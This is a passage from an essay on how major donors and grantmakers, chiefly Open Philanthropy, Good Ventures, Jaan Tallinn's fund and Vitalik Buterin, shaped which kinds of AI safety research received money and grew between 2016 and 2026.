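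Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to statements that are already true or false as a matter of logic but that nobody has time to work out. For example, the trillionth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who can't compute it might reasonably give a one in ten chance that it's a seven. The other result concerned how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. MIRI cared about this because an AI that rewrites its own code would have to work out whether to trust the next version.

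Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the first four results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that their review form began by asking which questions a paper addressed. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy judged it from a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's programme, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss it.

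The funder wanted to know how much progress MIRI had made and how relevant its programme was to reducing the danger from AI. The outside reviewers helped only with the first question, so the funder's own staff and advisers decided whether this kind of research was worth doing.

Most reviewers found the work technically difficult but unimpressive. The clear exception was a paper that its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Another paper got very mixed reviews. The funder summed up the advisers' view by comparing the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

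The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a vast scale. Open Philanthropy called its view of the programme's potential "particularly tentative".

It therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. It thought its judgment of the research might be wrong, since MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and it valued having people in the field who looked for ways that standard approaches could fail. The staff and advisers also agreed that MIRI deserved some money for its early writing, so part of the grant rewarded MIRI's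 arguments even though the funder doubted its research.

### MIRI's reply

MIRI accepted the money gratefully and admitted that the reviews were "generally negative". MIRI (2016) defended two papers that reviewers had called unimportant, saying they had led directly to logical induction, its newest result on logical uncertainty. MIRI suggested that if the reviewers had missed the papers' importance, it might have explained the papers badly, or their importance might have been hard to see from the papers alone.

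Soares (2016) answered the reviewers in more detail in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* and included predictions he had made beforehand. MIRI had given an 8 per cent chance that outside reviewers would think one of the two papers good, and a 20 per cent chance for the other.

MIRI clearly understood how other people would see its work. But it had also told the funder that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, the bad reviews were weak evidence against MIRI, and a donor who wanted to know whether the research was working would have had to rely mostly on MIRI's word.

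The two sides had also misunderstood each other. MIRI thought the advisers would need to discuss the technical details before they could see why the papers mattered, so it was surprised when the funder gave so much weight to what the advisers had written without those discussions.

MIRI mentioned, without complaining, that the four advisers had just written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" together and that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund related work. Amodei had also joined OpenAI, which got its $30 million the following year. The advisers therefore had a research programme of their own when they helped Open Philanthropy decide how much to give to a different one.

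There is little sign that they abused this position. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI, and Open Philanthropy left out older papers partly because he might have worked on them. The outside reviewers were unimpressed too. But Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty that Witt found in the Garland Fund. The people who know a small field best usually take a side in its debates, and their honest advice tends to favour work like their own.

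### What the decision changed

Open Philanthropy expected other donors to read its assessment, and chose $500,000 partly because it thought that sum would best signal its attitude to MIRI. With four days left in its fundraiser that autumn, MIRI had raised about $384,000, perhaps 35 to 60 per cent of what it would have expected based on past years. Some donors may have given less because they took the criticism seriously, because they thought MIRI no longer needed them now that it had a rich supporter, or for reasons unrelated to the grant.

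Open Philanthropy gave MIRI substantial funding. MIRI received about $2.6 million a year from the funder's 2017 and 2019 grants while they overlapped. That was well above the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016, and more than MIRI's total spending in 2015. MIRI grew, though much more slowly than the rest of the field.

MIRI also couldn't have used OpenAI's $30 million, at least not quickly. Soares, who ran it, said in 2016 that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. He would have put anything beyond that into prizes for solving open problems. A donor who loved agent foundations would have had to pay for new institutes, fellowships and professorships, and find people to fill them, to make the field as big as the alternatives.

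A donor's choice matters most when the recipient has no other source of funding. Campos and Schiff report a common defence of the OpenAI grant, that OpenAI would have raised the money from someone else or a little earlier than planned. If so, the grant did little to help OpenAI grow. MIRI had far fewer alternatives, and Open Philanthropy itself thought traditional funders were less likely to support MIRI than most other research Open Philanthropy might fund. Refusing MIRI a few million dollars may therefore have affected the balance between ideas more than giving OpenAI $30 million did.

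### The shift of influence after 2015

Campos and Schiff describe a "power shift" in 2015 and 2016, from the circle around MIRI to effective altruists with a less pessimistic view of AI safety. They name Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky as the main figures in the newer group. Both groups thought advanced AI might be catastrophic, but the newer one thought the technical problems were easier to solve and expected AI to improve gradually.

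Which safety research looks worthwhile depends heavily on whether AI improves gradually. If it does, researchers can try a safety method on today's systems, see where it fails and improve it before stronger systems arrive. If AI suddenly goes from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful, tests on weak systems may be a poor guide, and people will need a sound theory beforehand. A donor who has no doubts about the danger but expects gradual progress therefore has good reason to prefer empirical alignment research, experiments on real machine-learning systems aimed at making them behave as intended.

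According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy's money did much to spread the newer view. By 2023 the organisation had given the field $330 million, which funded fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organisations as well as MIRI. They write that this funding allowed it to "express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". A young researcher might have encountered the same preferences in a training course, at a conference and when applying for a first grant.

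Their account overstates the early money, because it counts the $1 billion of pledges to OpenAI as a donation. Karnofsky had also set out several of his disagreements with MIRI by 2012, before Open Philanthropy had funded any AI safety work, so money probably helped the less pessimistic view spread but did not create it. MIRI also kept some of its influence. Some prominent members of its circle went on to lead the newer organisations, and researchers still use terms it promoted, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility", which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

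### Whether deep learning would have done it anyway

Deep learning's success might be enough to explain the move to empirical research, even if donors had no influence. Once neural networks could do impressive things, researchers had something to experiment on, and companies would pay them well to do it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told the magazine that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models.

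Interest in AI safety has grown faster than any donor could easily have arranged. Applications to MATS, which pairs people starting out in the field with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But donors close to effective altruism pay for much of MATS and similar programmes, so they have some say over who gets in and what they learn.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks funders influence which research becomes popular in the field. He has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts inside an AI model do, "misguided", and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". He has his own research to promote, so he isn't a neutral source. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who work on interpretability, described its attractions more cheerfully.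 They wrote that students need advisers, "there is free pizza", and funders need people to give grants to.

The influence of deep learning is hard to separate from that of donors' choices because deep learning affected those choices. Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant to MIRI in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, when language models could have drawn far fewer people to the field. Yet its advisers doubted agent foundations largely because they thought deep learning might lead to powerful AI. Progress in deep learning had persuaded them early, and Open Philanthropy's money then gave their opinion more weight than other researchers' had.

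Their bet on deep learning looks good ten years later, which helps defend the donors' choice as sensible. But it doesn't show that experiments will be enough to make much more powerful systems safe, which MIRI doubted.

In the example of the two programmes of ten people, both causes could contribute to the gap. Suppose the funded programme would have grown by 30 per cent a year without the donor, because companies wanted its skills. After eight years it would have had about 82 people instead of 148, still far more than the other programme's 21. The donor would then be responsible for about half of the gap. Nobody has measured these growth rates for empirical research and agent foundations, so the donor's real share could be much higher or lower.

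### Papers, grants and missing money

A July 2026 count of events in the field's history offers some evidence on whether attention followed money. Its compiler sorted 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, into 18 lines of research. To measure scientific attention, the compiler also counted the preprints (papers put online before formal review) posted each year with certain keywords in their titles or abstracts.

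The number of matching interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, but recorded grants for interpretability totaled only about $1 million. The compiler estimated how many papers those grants would produce at the field's average number of papers per dollar, and interpretability had about 37 times as many.

The $1 million figure doesn't include what AI companies spend on their own research, which is probably the source of most interpretability funding. Anthropic and Google DeepMind produced much of the best-known work, and the figure leaves out the salaries and computers they paid for. It is therefore weaker evidence against the idea that donors decide what grows than it first appears.

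The comparison also excludes investments in start-ups, which the compiler recorded separately because investors expect a return. One start-up, Goodfire, raised $50 million to work on interpretability. Including that investment alone would multiply the recorded money by about fifty and eliminate the gap.

Some grants for interpretability may also be counted under other categories. Of the $764 million in grants counted, $326 million is classed as field-building, which includes fellowships, and a fellow can study interpretability. The count itemises only $177 million from Open Philanthropy, although the funder's annual totals come to about $305 million. The number of papers is uncertain too, because it depends on the search phrases, and a different number would change the gap. A search for the word "interpretability" alone returned papers from almost all of machine learning, so the compiler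 switched to narrower phrases, and the total fell severalfold.

Interpretability seems to have grown without many grants earmarked for it, though donors may have helped indirectly. Olah, a pioneer of the field, advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic, which raised early money from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Companies also select ideas. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work, which could affect the field more than the loss of a $1 million grant.

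Agent foundations showed the reverse pattern in the count, receiving more grant money than its number of papers would predict. This is only weak evidence that donors didn't neglect it, because paper counts are a poor measure of this research. The name is newer than the work, so a keyword search finds very little before 2024, and MIRI published only ten papers directly related to its technical programmes between January 2015 and March 2016. MIRI also turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, so donors' preferences can't be the only reason agent foundations declined.

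AI control is a better example of money coming first. It aims to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if the model has bad goals. Redwood Research, the group most associated with control, started in June 2021. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million that year and $10.7 million in 2022. Redwood had a formal research programme on control by 2023, and the number of papers on the subject rose later. Donors could hardly have chosen Redwood for a programme it had not yet worked out, so they probably chose it for its people.

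## Three ways of giving and how much control each leaves the donor

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna can turn down any grant their advisers recommend. Jaan Tallinn lets a panel's ratings determine much of his giving. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute a fortune in 2021 and let the institute decide how to spend it. If sincere donors determine which AI safety work grows, they should have the most influence when they can veto grants and the least when they have already given the money away.

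### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In the summer of 2024, Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work and would not normally take on new causes. It put the cuts at less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants, which would be at most $30 million if it was giving about $600 million a year. It did not close any programme entirely. It wrote that the decision did not reflect on the value of the groups' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. It also said that it had made the decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff.

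The couple were at least as worried about AI as before, and Moskovitz wrote at the time that AI safety seemed to deserve more of their resources. The withdrawal is therefore a good test of what effect donors' preferences can have when their belief in the danger hasn't weakened.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the work it would stop funding, so people in the field pieced one together. The list included work on wild animals, on farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, and on building the rationality community, the circle around the forum LessWrong. Good Ventures also declined to start funding research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, a field Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore.

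Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added right-leaning political work to the list. Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff only partly agreed. They said that Good Ventures did not want to fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, but that the boundaries were unclear and they regularly took such proposals to other donors. A commenter on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, an online discussion of the cuts, noted that Open Philanthropy had supported criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union in 2021. That grant came before the change, so it is weak evidence of what Good Ventures would have accepted in 2024.

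Good Ventures said that funding so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on work they felt "more bought in" to. Moskovitz told critics online that a grant took energy, attention and political influence as well as money, and caused him stress, and that he reached those limits before he ran out of money. In 2019, for example, the couple funded a group that later supported a controversial San Francisco district attorney. People in the city held the grant against Moskovitz, although he had not voted for the man.

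The donor's reasons varied by area. He said he might yet accept the case for helping insects instead of chickens or pigs, but years of thinking about it had not convinced him. He disliked the rationality community's habit of discussing offensive ideas on their merits, and he no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to "somebody I personally loathe".

### The forum that lost its funder

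Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, is the clearest case within AI safety. Open Philanthropy began to pull back from it in 2023. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. After the 2024 decision, Good Ventures would not accept recommendations to fund any of Lightcone's work.

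Habryka believes that most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff still thought LessWrong well worth funding. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some of Open Philanthropy's own data supports his claim. In 2020 it asked people doing work it valued what had helped them get there, and used the answers to estimate how much each organisation spent per unit of impact. The estimate was $46 for LessWrong and $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The survey was only one input to Open Philanthropy's decisions, and it was four years old by the time of the withdrawal. Still, cutting LessWrong would have been odd if the couple had considered only cost-effectiveness.

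LessWrong had also helped spread the worry about AI that the couple came to share. Donors can evidently accept a conclusion and still stop funding the community that did much to develop it.

Habryka also says the new rule worked more like a blacklist than a list of closed programmes, because a group that did any work in a dropped area could lose its funding for everything else. Several Open Philanthropy staff confirmed this to him. Moskovitz didn't accept every part of Habryka's description, but he agreed that he had used "broad strokes". He said he had first tried to make finer distinctions but couldn't tell from a proposal which grants he would later regret. If Habryka is right, the 5 per cent figure understates the effect, because a group might abandon a small project in a dropped area to protect a large one elsewhere.

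### Who replaced the money

Other donors replaced some of the money quickly, mostly for a limited time. Open Philanthropy's grant of $2 million a year, which ended in June 2026, had covered about half the budget of the Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, the Navigation Fund, a new foundation backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, planned to give the charity about $1 million for the rest of that year. The fund made a similar, non-binding promise to the other groups that had been receiving regular grants for neglected animals.

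The charity thought the Navigation Fund had a moderate chance of renewing the grant for 2027 and a low chance after that. It planned to stop relying on either funder by the end of 2027, and expected to cut its funding for academic researchers by 50 to 80 per cent. So even where another rich donor stepped in within months, the withdrawal probably meant less research and fewer newcomers to the field.

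Lightcone had a harder time, partly because it had also lost money when FTX collapsed. Its spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million in 2023, when Buterin and McCaleb each gave it $1 million. Tallinn remained its main institutional supporter. At the end of 2025 it was asking the public for $2 million to get through 2026, and Habryka expected to close Lightcone if it raised less than $1.4 million. Its Berkeley venue was still open in April 2026.

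Research on the possible moral status of AI systems recovered best. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced a joint programme of grants and fellowships from Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. That October, Good Ventures reversed its position and became open to funding the subject, along with a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* opened another round of applications, which closed in July 2026. The couple's refusal seems to have delayed the field but not stopped it. AI companies had also taken an interest by then, and Anthropic devoted 22 of the 123 pages of its report on Claude 4 to whether the model might matter morally.

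### More donors, the same advisers

Moskovitz argued in 2024 that his power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other funders rather than from his board seat, which he said he would be happy to give up. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called relying so heavily on one funder a structural risk. Both men wanted more donors, and Open Philanthropy began looking for them.

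Berger (2025) reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that donors other than Good Ventures had supplied about 15 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. He wrote that it was becoming wrong to think of the organisation as "a single unified funder". When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it also turned its programmes into funds that several donors can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the total for 2025 was more than $1 billion, about a fifth of it from donors other than Good Ventures.

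Most of this growth has probably not reached AI safety. When the organisation changed its name, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million on the organisation's advice, mostly to global health. The first large shared fund is for work against lead poisoning.

Having more donors also doesn't necessarily mean that more people make the decisions. Suppose five donors pay into one fund and a single programme officer chooses the grants. A researcher whom one donor dislikes may now find it easier to get money, since the other four can pay, but a researcher whose work the officer thinks misguided is no better off. As Berger says, a shared fund is convenient for groups that would otherwise have to approach many funders, but it also makes their grants depend on one person's judgement. Tuna told Stanford PACS that many donors now would rather use an existing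 organisation than develop their own strategies, so the advisers' opinions may come to matter more and the donors' less.

### How Tallinn's panel divides the money

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of "recommenders" to judge the applicants. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation, and the estimate usually falls as the organisation gets more money. A computer then works out where the money would go if each recommender had a share to spend.

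A simplified case has two recommenders, Anna and Ben, and two applicants, a research laboratory and a campaign group. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks successive grants of $50,000 would do.

| Recommender and applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, laboratory | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Anna, campaign group | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben, laboratory | 4 | 1 | 0 |
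| Ben, campaign group | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose Anna and Ben each have $100,000 to spend and take turns making grants. Anna gives $50,000 to the laboratory, and Ben gives $50,000 to the campaign group. On her second turn, Anna rates a second grant to the laboratory at 6 and a second grant to the campaign group at 3, so she chooses the laboratory. Ben chooses the campaign group again. Each applicant ends up with $100,000.

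Now suppose Tallinn trusts Ben more and gives him $150,000 and Anna $50,000. Anna still puts all her money into the laboratory, and Ben puts all his into the campaign group. The campaign group gets $150,000 and the laboratory's grant falls by half to $50,000, though neither recommender has changed a rating.

The real process involves many more applicants, and the recommenders revise their numbers as they talk, but Tallinn keeps this kind of influence. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the final amounts come from numbers that both the funder and the recommenders supply, and that some grants may fall through if Tallinn finds them too difficult to complete. He also sets out his priorities for applicants before a round begins.

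Tallinn can also make separate arrangements with a recipient. When FTX's bankrupt estate reclaimed money from Lightcone, he helped pay the settlement. In return, he expected to pay Lightcone only half of what future panels recommended, however highly they rated it, until he had withheld a total of $1.29 million.

The choice of recommenders may matter more than any of these adjustments. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve recommenders. Two of the six on the main panel, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, run MIRI, whose research Open Philanthropy's advisers had found unimpressive in 2016. Another panel member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped build the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. Smaller panels considered applications with fairness and freedom in mind, and included people from outside Tallinn's usual circle,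 such as Irene Solaiman of the AI platform Hugging Face.

A different panel would surely have produced different grants. But the method lets Tallinn fund things he might not have chosen himself, because one enthusiastic recommender can direct money to a group that the others rate poorly. The fund also bars recommenders from judging groups they are too close to. This rule has excluded about half of the recommenders in Lightcone's case, and it can reduce funding for groups with many friends in a small field.

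The 2025 round was far larger than the minimum Tallinn had pledged. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gave an expected total of $34.92 million. One recipient was the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists $1,535,000 for the group and up to $500,000 more to match other people's donations. For 2026, the fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million, with results due in the autumn.

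### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

Buterin gave up far more control than Tallinn. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him half of its coins without his asking. In May 2021, when a craze had made them worth billions of dollars on paper, he gave many of them to charity. One of these gifts was $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, and Weiss-Blatt counts it in her total for the field.

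That figure is the market price multiplied by the number of coins, and nobody can sell so many coins of a new currency without pushing the price down. The institute's proceeds therefore depended on how fast it sold and who was buying. But even a tenth of that figure would have been more than six times Musk's $10 million. Weiss-Blatt's statement that Musk supplied nearly 90 per cent of the institute's funds can't include this gift, so it is poor evidence of who was funding the institute when it published its pause letter in 2023.

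Buterin seems to have attached no conditions. The institute created doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in his name, and it has awarded some of its grants using the same rating method as Tallinn's fund. It also had enough money to campaign for slower AI development without asking anyone's permission.

Buterin still chose to give a sum worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper to this institute rather than to MIRI or Open Philanthropy. Its leaders could then spend the money on their own judgement. He therefore had a great deal of influence over which organisation grew, but much less over which ideas it would support.

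Moskovitz once proposed giving a large sum to an independent organisation that would make its own grants, so that he could tell critics the decisions were out of his hands. His team told him this was naive because people would blame him anyway, and he came to agree. A donor who cares what others do in his name has a reason to keep control, even if he would rather not use it.

### Guessing what a funder will like

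A dominant funder may not need to reject any proposals if applicants guess what it wants and propose only that. This would be hard to detect, because a project that nobody proposes leaves no record, and a researcher who drops an idea to please a funder may look just like one who has lost interest in it.

The best evidence comes from Moskovitz. After Habryka described the field's reaction to the 2024 withdrawal, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. He was relying on Habryka's account, but a donor has little reason to admit to such an effect unless he finds it believable.

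Open Philanthropy had to anticipate his wishes too. Berger announced in 2024 that it would set a higher bar for grants likely to take up much of Good Ventures' limited time. Open Philanthropy would therefore reject some proposals before the donors saw them, and applicants had to guess what it thought the donors would accept.

Applicants describe the same pressure. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article critical of the field's funding, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, who wrote in 2026 that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He may have been inclined to blame the system because Coefficient Giving had declined his request for $1 million, but applicants who succeed have even less reason to complain in public.

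Redwood Research reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The fall may reflect only the timing of large grants, since American charities often record several years' funding at once, and Coefficient Giving gave it $36 million in November 2025. Even so, an organisation whose income can swing that much on one funder's decision has good reason to consider what that funder likes.

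Open Philanthropy's staff reply that they work happily with people who criticise them, and they have collected examples of grantees attacking the leading AI companies. The examples are real, but criticising an AI company is much safer for a grantee than criticising its own funder. Habryka did tell Moskovitz publicly that he thought the couple's giving as a whole was bad for the world, but by then he had little of their funding left to lose.

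A stronger reply is that the funders disagree. Tallinn kept funding Lightcone after Good Ventures stopped, and put MIRI's leaders on a panel that judged other groups. A researcher turned down by one funder can therefore try another. But the funders differ greatly in size. Tallinn's fund expected to distribute slightly less in its entire 2025 round than Coefficient Giving gave Redwood in a single grant that November.

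Governments and companies now also pay for much of the work, although the US National Science Foundation ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy.
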